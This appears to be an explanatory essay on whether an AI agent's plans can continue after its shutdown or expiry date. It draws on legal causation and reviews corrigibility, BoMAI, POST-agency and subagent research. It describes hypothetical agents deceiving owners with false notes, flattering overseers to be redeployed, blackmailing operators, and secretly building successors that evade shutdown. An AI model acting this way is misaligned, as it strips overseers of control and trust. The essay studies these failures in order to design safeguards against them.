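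The judges relied on a principle from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" of a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second means to exploit the situation and isn't acting in concert with the first. The judges recognised exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake, but not for persuasion. They quoted the lawyer Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but doesn't cause it the way a stove causes a kettle to boil.

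Honoré makes a similar distinction in the 2005 version of *Causation in the Law* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives another person caused what that person did, but we don't say this of someone who only gave advice. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the importance Hart and Honoré give to choice.

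By analogy, restarting the robot is an intervening act if its owner knows what it did and considers her options, but not if she relies on the false note.

The analogy is useful but fails in several places. Most importantly, courts ask who is responsible, but a plan can continue through someone who is fully responsible for their own acts. Williams explained that lawyers needed the idea of an accomplice because a person who suggests a crime doesn't cause it. A burglar who freely follows a friend's plan causes the theft but is still carrying out the friend's plan.

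The same goes for the people who found an expired agent's letter asking them to keep a room at 20°C. They are free to ignore it at any time, but if they would have kept the room at 17°C had the letter asked for that, they are carrying out the agent's plan. The plan ends if they decide for themselves how warm they want the room, even if they settle on 20°C, because the temperature then depends on what they want rather than on what the agent wanted.

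Another difference is that the legal test usually involves wrongdoing. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, an intervening person breaks the causal chain only if they act with great culpability, usually intending the harm. An owner who restarts a robot needn't be doing anything wrong. The entry also lists the condition that the first person didn't supply the second person's motive, which applies much better to the robot case.

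The law also limits responsibility for reasons that have little to do with plans. Honoré argues that the limits help people see their successes as their own, since otherwise a student's exam result would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible. Only people and institutions such as companies can bear legal responsibility, so a court couldn't hold the robot itself responsible.

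A judge quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve relied on the textbook *Clerk & Lindsell*, which says that the law has no precise or consistent test either and suggests asking, among other things, whether the intervention was foreseeable. Foreseeability would be a poor guide here, because after a year in the house the robot may be able to predict its owner's free choices almost perfectly without controlling them.

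### If people had wanted something else

A more direct test is whether the outcome would have changed if people had wanted something else. The owner might have changed her mind at 10:15, when the robot was off and couldn't respond, or she might have wanted something different since breakfast, when the robot still had time to adapt. As with the mouse on the ice, the test can detect a planner that works around people only if the planner has a chance to learn about the change.

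Suppose the robot's goal is for the household's towels to be folded every day, including after its expiration date. At 10:30 the owner reads an accurate list of what it did. She could restart it on the towels, have it water the plants, fold the towels herself or leave them unfolded. She restarts it on the towels. If she had wanted the plants watered instead, whether since 10:15 or since breakfast, the robot would be watering them now, so its old plan is over even though it is folding towels again. She may still use its notes and drop them when they stop suiting her.

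But suppose she presses start every morning out of habit. Nobody has misled her or limited her options, but she hasn't deliberated. If changing the settings takes five minutes, she will change them only if she wants a different result enough to spend that time. Whether the robot's plan continues then depends on who set the default. If the robot programmed the start button to mean "towels", her habit carries out a plan the robot stored. If the manufacturer did, the robot's plan plays no part in the daily folding.

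Notes are harder to judge. A true and complete note is like Williams's urging, and leaves the choice with her. With the false note about guests arriving at two, the robot was steering through her, although it had finished doing so by 10:10. If she had wanted a quiet day since breakfast, the robot could have written a different lie, for example that the dryer's alarm would sound all afternoon unless somebody finished the load, and she would have restarted it anyway. She appears to be in control because she might have left the robot off if she had decided at 10:15 that she wanted quiet more than tidy towels. The note is a stored plan, because nothing will invent another story if she learns the truth at eleven.

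A note can also mislead without containing anything false, for example by giving three good reasons to continue and omitting the burning smell from the iron. Even if the advice is honest, it may be impossible to know whether she would have decided differently without it. As Honoré notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, often we know only that someone's reasons were together enough.

Finally, the robot might have spent its last hour cancelling the cleaner, giving away the ironing board and locking all its own functions except laundry. The owner could leave it off, but she would have nothing clean to wear, so she has little choice. Changing what she wants, at breakfast or at 10:15, makes no difference. Necessity is one of the law's exceptions, so her decision doesn't break the link between the robot and the folding. But this doesn't mean the robot is still planning. If she finds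 a way to unlock it, nothing will act to stop her. Her lack of options is an after-effect, like the warmth of the insulated room.

| Why she restarted the robot | If she had changed her mind at 10:15 | If she had wanted otherwise since breakfast | The robot's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chose among real options | Different outcome | Different outcome | Over |
| Habit | Different if she minded enough | Different if she minded enough | A stored plan if the robot set the default, otherwise over |
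| She believed a false note | Probably different | Same outcome | A stored plan that works through her |
| She had one practicable option | Same outcome | Same outcome | Over, with a lasting after-effect |

The last row needs another check, because people may lack options for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the house never had a cleaner or an ironing board, she would have had just as few options even if the robot had no goals for anything after 10:10.

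### An agent with nothing to gain once the door opens

Designers can try to remove an agent's reason to influence what people do after it stops. This is the aim of BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), the agent in a closed room. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) set out the design and prove a theorem about it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*.

BoMAI acts by printing short texts on a screen, and the human operator in the room types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends *before* the door opens. Any steps left in the episode get a reward of 0. The operator can then leave, and no new episode begins until an operator starts one. In episode *i*, with *m* steps, BoMAI at step *j* maximises

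$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right]$$

The sum contains only rewards from the current episode, so whatever the operator does outside comes too late to change it.

As we saw earlier, BoMAI might still believe that its reward is the number the computer has stored, which somebody could change later. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, this hypothesis fits the record as well as the true one does. An agent that believed it might trick the operator into starting something outside that ended with a change to the computer's memory. Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to

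$$\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

A model of the room alone should need less memory than one that also tracks the operator after he leaves. If each extra memory cell halves a model's starting probability (β = 1/2) and tracking him takes ten more cells, the larger model starts out 1,024 times less likely, other things being equal.

Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if its rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode brought about. Their theorem is

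$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}\big]=1$$

So designers can make this probability as close to 1 as they like by penalising memory use heavily enough. The paper assumes that BoMAI's candidate models include the true environment, and that its candidate policies include that of a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. The paper also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

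These are strong assumptions. BoMAI is impossible to run, because including the true environment would mean simulating the entire world alongside many alternatives. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment, but Cohen and colleagues offer this only as a proof of concept. The theorem also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. For earlier episodes, they argue informally that it will learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

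The operator still leaves the room having read whatever BoMAI wrote. In the 2020 conference version, Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI can affect the outside world only by making him its "agent", whether or not he knows it. BoMAI has a reason to be convincing, but it has a reason to be correct only as far as he can tell the difference, so he might leave with a persuasive but useless cancer treatment. This resembles the robot's false note, but the robot lied to get towels folded after 10:10, while BoMAI would be seeking a reward it receives before the door opens. Any harm the treatment does outside is an after-effect. People can also improve between episodes. If they find a fault in one proposal, they can go back in and ask BoMAI for the best argument against the next.

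Blackmail is a more serious concern, because BoMAI could demand a high reward and threaten damage outside if it doesn't get one. Cohen and colleagues answer that the operator would have to do the damage himself, so he can avoid it by doing nothing. This defense works as long as he can tell which of his later actions would be harmful.

### A pause for people to decide

Davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* is an early draft of a larger system that also relies on people to decide whether its agents run again. In 2024 he wrote that his later work on "Safeguarded AI" had made the draft largely outdated. The name comes from Drexler, who contrasts an "agency", in which tasks have limits on time and budget and people stay involved, with a single agent that has open-ended goals. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* compares the design to an international organisation.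 A model generates high-level strategies, and separate reinforcement learning agents, each with a time-bound goal, carry out the parts.

In the architecture davidad describes, agents pause at two levels. Top-level agents have time limits on the order of days, after which human operators deliberate about whether to redeploy them. These agents give most of the work to lower-level agents with much tighter limits, and the top-level model decides whether to redeploy those. Only the top-level pause returns control to people. When a lower-level agent's time runs out, the top-level model is still working on the same task, so the planning can continue through hundreds of these expirations.

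A pause gives people a decision to make and may give the agent a reason to influence that decision. This is why davidad requires that learning not pass back across the pause. Suppose the laundry robot folds 10 units per run, and its owner grants it a second run half the time. The robot could spend one step writing a flattering report instead of folding, which would raise the chance of a second run to 80%.

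| What training counts | Fold throughout | Write the report | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs | 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 | 9 + 0.8 × 10 = 17 | To write it |
| Only the run before the pause | 10 | 9 | To fold |

In the training code, the developer therefore has to treat the pause as a termination instead of a truncation.

For assistants that work for the same person over a long period, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) recommends almost the opposite. In Su's model, the agent works harder if it expects to continue, because the value of the next period enters its utility with a weight δ. Replacing the agent sets δ to zero. The evidence on continuity comes from simulations, and Su acknowledges that a designer has to limit the agent's incentive to preserve itself. The same δ increases both effort and the incentive for self-preservation, so if the prospect of another run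 makes the robot fold faster, it can also give the robot a reason to write the flattering report.

Blocking credit across the pause also doesn't stop people from selecting for flattery. If the owner keeps the versions whose reports please her and deletes the others, the remaining versions will tend to write pleasing reports. The same kind of selection produced the robots that sorted the baskets for the next shift.

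### A nanny that has to leave

Goertzel's AI Nanny would have, as one of its own goals, to give way to a more intelligent AI before its 200 years are up. This hand-over may be both the end of the Nanny's plan and the plan's last step. Similarly, a regent who rules for a child king has to give up power when the king comes of age. That duty is part of the regency, but what the king does afterwards is not. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" for a similar reason, since a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He writes that he has no idea what happens after the 200 years, and that this is the whole point.

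A regent who picks the king's tutors, ministers and wife may go on ruling through him. The Nanny could likewise keep its influence if it chooses the AI that takes over. Many possible systems would be "more intelligent", and the Nanny could favour one that would keep pursuing its predecessor's other goals. The plan would then continue after the hand-over. Fixing the date doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't determine who receives control.

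The Nanny would also have about eight generations to shape what people want. Goertzel gives it a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, so people's wishes constrain it. But if the Nanny helped to form those wishes, we learn less by asking what would have happened if people had wanted something else.

If people still haven't solved the hard problems when the Nanny's time is up, Goertzel suggests that they could launch it again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. If people really debated the relaunch first, it would be a new decision. But the Nanny is also supposed to prevent technologies that threaten its work. If 200 years of this have left no other system able to do the job, relaunching the Nanny may be their only practical option.

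A fixed date also keeps people from taking control back early. If they found a good alternative after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, though Goertzel thinks they would be living well in the meantime. If they found a fatal flaw soon after launch, he concedes that they couldn't undo the mistake. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* mentions ending the delay when predetermined conditions are met instead. This could tie the hand-over to what people have worked out, but somebody would have to judge whether the conditions hold while the Nanny was still in charge. The entry also reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems it is meant to give people time to solve. Goertzel's later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, includes a version that would hold back superhuman AI forever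 and so may not need a hand-back.

### A pause and a restart at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real re-initialisation on a much smaller scale. The company had designed a model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their tests had missed, and they paused access. They built new tests based on what they had seen and trained the model further, partly so that it would remember its instructions during long sessions. They also added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of judging each action separately, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. They then restored limited access.

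OpenAI seems to have chosen to run the model again rather than doing so by default. It could have left the model off, and it changed both the model and the conditions it would run under. It also didn't have to rely on the model's account of itself. Staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

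If a plan existed only in the record of one session, restoring access to the model doesn't by itself restore the plan, though reopening that session could.

The monitor can also hand back control on a smaller scale, within a session, by pausing the work and alerting the user. The user looks at what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI has been adjusting the system to interrupt less often without weakening it. Fewer interruptions would speed up the work and could also improve the user's decisions, because someone who has dismissed fifty false alarms may dismiss the next alert without looking.

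## Can a shutdown rule cover successors?

A rule that "the agent must be off from 10:10" covers a successor only if the successor counts as part of the agent. If the agent is one machine running one program, the laundry robot can obey by halting while a second robot goes on folding in the hallway. If two robots that share a project are one agent, as Korsgaard's view allows, the same halt breaks the rule because part of the agent is still running. A rule that explicitly mentions successors is therefore safer. The agent also needs a reason to follow the rule, which has proved difficult to provide.

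### Helpers without an off switch

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Such an agent may create new agents only if those are corrigible too. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent with a shutdown button behave this way. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button, have no reason to prevent or cause the press, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise get on with its task.

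Their first attempt scores the agent by a task utility *U*_N if nobody presses the button and by a shutdown utility *U*_S if somebody does. If shutting down pays too little, the agent will make sacrifices to prevent the press, and if it pays too much, the agent will make sacrifices to cause it. They therefore tried a version of *utility indifference*, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, which adds a correction *f* to the second case:

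$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody presses}\end{cases}\qquad f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a]$$

Here *a* is the agent's action before it learns whether the button was pressed. The correction makes both outcomes worth the same to the agent, so it won't give up anything to make either more likely. But the correction also cancels any penalty for building a disobedient helper.

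Suppose the laundry robot is building a helper and can save a tenth of a unit by leaving out the helper's stop button. The designers have set *U*_S to −1,000 if the helper keeps going after a press.

| Helper | Value if nobody presses | *U*_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Without one | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

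Soares and colleagues prove that the robot would leave the button out no matter how large the penalty or how small the saving. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which can lead them to take bad gambles.

Soares and colleagues left this problem open. They rejected adding a separate penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons because it would give the agent a reason to search for something that does the same job but falls outside the penalty's definition. If the penalty mentions robots, for example, the laundry robot might write a program for the dryer instead. Telling the agent to keep its successors obedient above all else doesn't work either, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut everything down.

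Some later definitions of the shutdown problem leave successors out. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) deliberately sets aside the requirement to preserve people's control as the system evolves. He requires only that an agent shut down on request in the relevant circumstances, not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The laundry robot could meet all three conditions while its helper kept working.

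*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes successors in its definition of shutdown. In its model, shutdown has happened only when the AI system and any subagents have shut down. The paper treats this as separate from the agent's decision to obey, because an agent that has already created disobedient subagents may be unable to shut down even if it tries.

### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

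Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A *trajectory* is a complete course of events, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. A shirt-folding robot trained this way might prefer folding nine shirts to folding five if it shuts down at 10:10 either way. But it would have no preference between shutting down at 10:10 and at 10:20, however many shirts it folded in each case.

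Real choices are rarely between certain outcomes. Thornley argues that a competent agent never completely rules out any shutdown time, so each of its options gives some probability to every length. In one of his examples, an agent that makes paperclips can allow people to shut it down or resist:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
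|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser would resist, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. But resisting loses a paperclip, so allowing shutdown is better if we compare the options at each length separately. Thornley proves that agents never give something up just to make one length more likely than another, provided they have his proposed preferences and meet some conditions he expects competent agents to satisfy anyway. He calls this *Neutrality*. Since resisting almost always uses time or energy that could have gone into the task, a neutral agent will almost always let people shut it down.

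With a few more conditions he gets a full rule for choosing between options *X* and *Y*, called *Neutrality+*. The agent chooses *X* if

$$\sum_{\ell}u_\ell(X_\ell)>\sum_{\ell}u_\ell(Y_\ell)$$

where *X*_ℓ is what *X* leads to if shutdown comes after length ℓ, and *u*_ℓ is the utility of that. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option. Without those probabilities, the agent behaves as if it couldn't affect when it shuts down, even if it knows that it can. It can still make long-term investments, as a person might who was certain that nothing they did could change their date of death.

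Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so the laundry robot's trajectory ends when that robot gets the signal, even if a second robot is still folding. If the robot has an expiration date and expects the signal at step ten whatever it does, building a successor doesn't make any trajectory length more likely, so Neutrality doesn't discourage building one. The robot again compares 10 units for working alone with the units for building, which are 28 if it cares about folding after its own shutdown and 8 if it doesn't. The same goes for other lengths. If the signal came at step five, a robot that cared about later folding would compare 5 units for working alone with 3 + 20 = 23 for building.

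A designer could instead measure a trajectory's length up to the point when the whole line of robots has stopped. Building a successor would then make the trajectory longer, and the robot wouldn't give up any units for extra length. If the line runs for thirty steps, building gives 8 + 20 = 28 units, but the robot would have folded 30 if it had run that long by itself. Building is worse at every other length too, so the robot works alone. A successor that folded twice as fast might still be worth building, because it would get more done in the same time. But the designer would now have to specify which machines belong to the line, so the problem of wording the rule would come up again in training the robot's preferences.

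### The secret successor

When Thornley posted an earlier version of the proposal online, a commenter imagined a paperclip-making agent that cares about the total number of paperclips in the long run and secretly builds a successor with no shutdown button. If it built the successor openly, people would probably shut the agent down, and they would also fight the successor. The agent ignores the first effect, which concerns only when it is shut down, but not the second. If the agent stays on long enough to finish the successor, the successor will make more paperclips if nobody knows about it, so neutrality doesn't rule out secrecy. Once the successor is running, switching off the original doesn't change the number of paperclips.

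Thornley replied that if an agent acts openly and people don't shut it down, this is evidence that they will cooperate with it, which gives the agent a reason to be open. The commenter doubted that anyone could say why people had failed to intervene in such an unlikely case. The commenter also said the example was a worst case meant to show that the guarantee can fail, not a realistic prediction.

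In the January 2026 version of the paper, Thornley answers the general worry that new agents might resist shutdown. The easiest way for an AI to make a new agent is to copy itself, and a copy of a neutral agent is neutral too. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, the AI would probably have to set up a training process, and it would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what the AI wants. Thornley also thinks people could watch for and train against this one activity more easily than every possible way of resisting shutdown.

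This is a good answer for a robot that copies itself, but weaker for one that books another maker's machine online, since that machine already exists and needs no training. Even a neutral copy has its own shutdown signal. If the owner signals only the original, the copy isn't resisting shutdown by continuing to fold. She can't stop the copy unless she knows it exists, so secrecy still matters.

Thornley also describes a case in which a neutral agent builds a machine to resist shutdown on its behalf. The agent is about to learn the result of a coin toss. If it loses, it will earn nothing more. If it wins, it could earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will protect it from shutdown only if it wins. With the robot, a larger share of late shutdowns follow a win, so the expected total given a late shutdown rises from $2.50 to $3.33.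 The total given an early shutdown is $2 whether or not it builds the robot. The neutral agent therefore builds it. Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble in practice, because the agent has to use resources to commit itself in advance. After the toss, resisting would no longer be worthwhile. But building a machine is one of the easier ways for an agent to commit itself, so designers should examine this case especially closely.

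### Power in a subagent's hands

Designers can also limit how much an agent's actions change its power, without listing everything it might build. *Attainable utility preservation*, proposed by Turner and two colleagues, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. If the laundry robot builds a strong, obedient helper, it becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so it is penalised.

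Stuart Armstrong pointed out that such a measure covers the agent's *own* power and can miss power held by a subagent. Suppose the robot scores 10 for what it could achieve, and a powerful helper at its command would raise the score to 50. If the robot has the helper restrain it until its own score is 10 again, the penalty may disappear, even though the helper can still do everything it could before.

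One reply is that the robot would need several steps to do this, and a measure applied at every step could penalise it before it finished. Whether that happens depends on what the measure compares each step with and whether the robot can find a single action that does both jobs. Another reply is that the formula is at fault, not the aim, because an agent gains power, in the ordinary sense of the word, when a strong ally shares its goal. But a formula that counted allies would need a way to recognise them.

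### Values that successors inherit

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores instead of one. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the best policy always proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it.

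In the longer version, the agent can also *spawn* another agent from source code, trained weights or a prompt. Every spawned agent must shut down on request, leave the off switch alone, and spawn only agents that meet these conditions. So if the second robot builds a third, the third must meet them too.

The main theorem for this version allows for errors. It limits the probability that, at any point in *T* rounds, the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible:

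$$P(\text{failure})\le\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)C_\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$$

The first ε is how far the agent's planning falls short of the best, and the second is how inaccurately it has learned the scores. *C*_Δ is smaller when the safety margins are larger. γ is the discount factor, and if it is a half or more, the designer also has to restrict the size of the rewards. The sum at the end grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.9, it is about 17 over ten rounds and about 339,000 over a hundred, so the errors have to be tiny for the limit to be useful in a long run. An early expiration date makes the guarantee much more useful because it keeps the sum small.

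Because Nayebi defines the spawn action so that every new agent inherits the five scores, the theorem doesn't show that the agent would *choose* to build obedient successors. The definition could work well if the agent's software has only one way to start another agent and always copies the scores when it does. But it wouldn't cover the robot booked online unless the designers treated the booking as spawning.

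The design also only partly protects against Armstrong's loophole. Its score for avoiding irreversible effects is based on attainable utility preservation, but it tracks quantities that the designer chooses. The designer could include one that depends on which subagents are running, since the model includes a record of them, but the proofs don't require this.

Attackers might also overwrite a spawned agent's values. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever break the conditions. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that does nothing until the program finishes, then misbehaves. Predicting whether that agent will ever misbehave means predicting whether the program will ever finish, which Alan Turing showed no general method can do for all programs. But Nayebi also shows that a computer can check an agent's behavior over a fixed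 number of steps in a reasonable time. A successor with its own expiration date is therefore easier to check than an open-ended one, as long as it doesn't leave a successor of its own. The check also needs a full description of the successor's surroundings, which nobody has for a real laundry room.

Waiting for approval before each action would make the robot slow. Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem have generally greatly reduced performance, and that whether that loss is justified depends on how strongly agents would really resist shutdown.

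### Three ways to word the rule

Suppose the owner wants nothing to continue the robot's plan after 10:10. She also wants to keep what the robot made and be free to restart it. By 10:10 the robot has made a folding board, set the dryer to run at noon, and started a program that can find new ways to get the laundry done. At 10:30 she reads an accurate account of all this and decides to restart the robot on the towels.

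A shutdown rule could specify what must stop by *identity* ("this program"), by *origin* ("this run and anything it created") or by *function* ("anything pursuing this program's goal").

| Wording | Folding board (finished tool) | Noon dryer cycle (stored script) | Planning program (successor) | Restart the owner chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leaves it alone | Misses it | Misses it, unless copies count as the same program | Wrongly forbids it |
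| Origin | Wrongly includes it | Covers it | Covers it | Allows it, but not the robot's old notes |
| Function | Leaves it alone | Unclear | Covers it | Wrongly forbids it |

The identity rule is the easiest to enforce, because a timer can do it, but also the easiest to evade, because the robot could change one line of its code and start the result under another name. The rule also forbids the owner's restart, since she would be running the same program. Wording the rule to cover only "this run" would permit her restart. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats shutdown as the end of a run, after which people can choose what to do next and begin a new one. But a copy that the robot started at 10:08 is also a different run, so this wording would let it continue.

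Soares and colleagues, Carey and Everitt, and Nayebi all use some form of the origin rule. Read literally, it covers too much. The folding board has nothing to switch off, so someone might think they have to destroy it, and the owner couldn't use the robot's list of which towels were still wet. The rule also misses the machine the robot booked online and the cleaning firm it hired, because the robot created neither. If a false note persuaded the owner to restart the robot, the rule would allow the new run because she would have started it.

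The function rule covers the booked machine if it has taken on the robot's goal. Whether it covers the dryer depends on what "pursuing" means. If pursuing a goal means finding new ways to reach it, the dryer can carry on, but if it means doing anything that serves the goal, the rule covers both the dryer and the washing machine. The rule would also stop a flatmate's robot that had always folded shirts, but it would miss the cleaning firm, whose only goal is its fee. If the robot's goal is folded laundry, the rule could also miss a successor that does only part of the job, such as pairing socks for another machine to fold. Finally, someone has to work out each machine's goal, and there may not be enough time to do that before 10:10.

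A more practical rule would also go by origin, but exempt finished objects and records. By 10:10, the robot could be required to stop, or hand over to a named person, every process, scheduled job, order and agent that it had started, hired or instructed, along with anything those had started in turn. Only a person could begin a new run, after seeing the full list of these activities. The rule would cover the dryer, the planning program, the booked machine and the cleaning firm, but not the folding board or the flatmate's robot. It would also allow the restart at 10:30. But it relies on the list being complete, so the owner would need a way to check it that didn't depend on the robot, such as records of the robot's payments and network traffic.

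The rule also has to specify how things should stop. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal arrives when it is halfway through constructing a building. Halting the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building might keep parts of the agent running for days. One solution is to let a short list of safety tasks continue after the main date, with their own later end date and no permission to start anything new.

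Clear instructions seem to reduce current models' resistance to shutdown. Thorstad cites a follow-up to Palisade Research's shutdown experiments, in which a Google DeepMind team told three models exactly how to shut themselves down and the resistance disappeared. But those models only had to stop themselves. A model that has started other agents would need equally exact instructions for stopping each of them.
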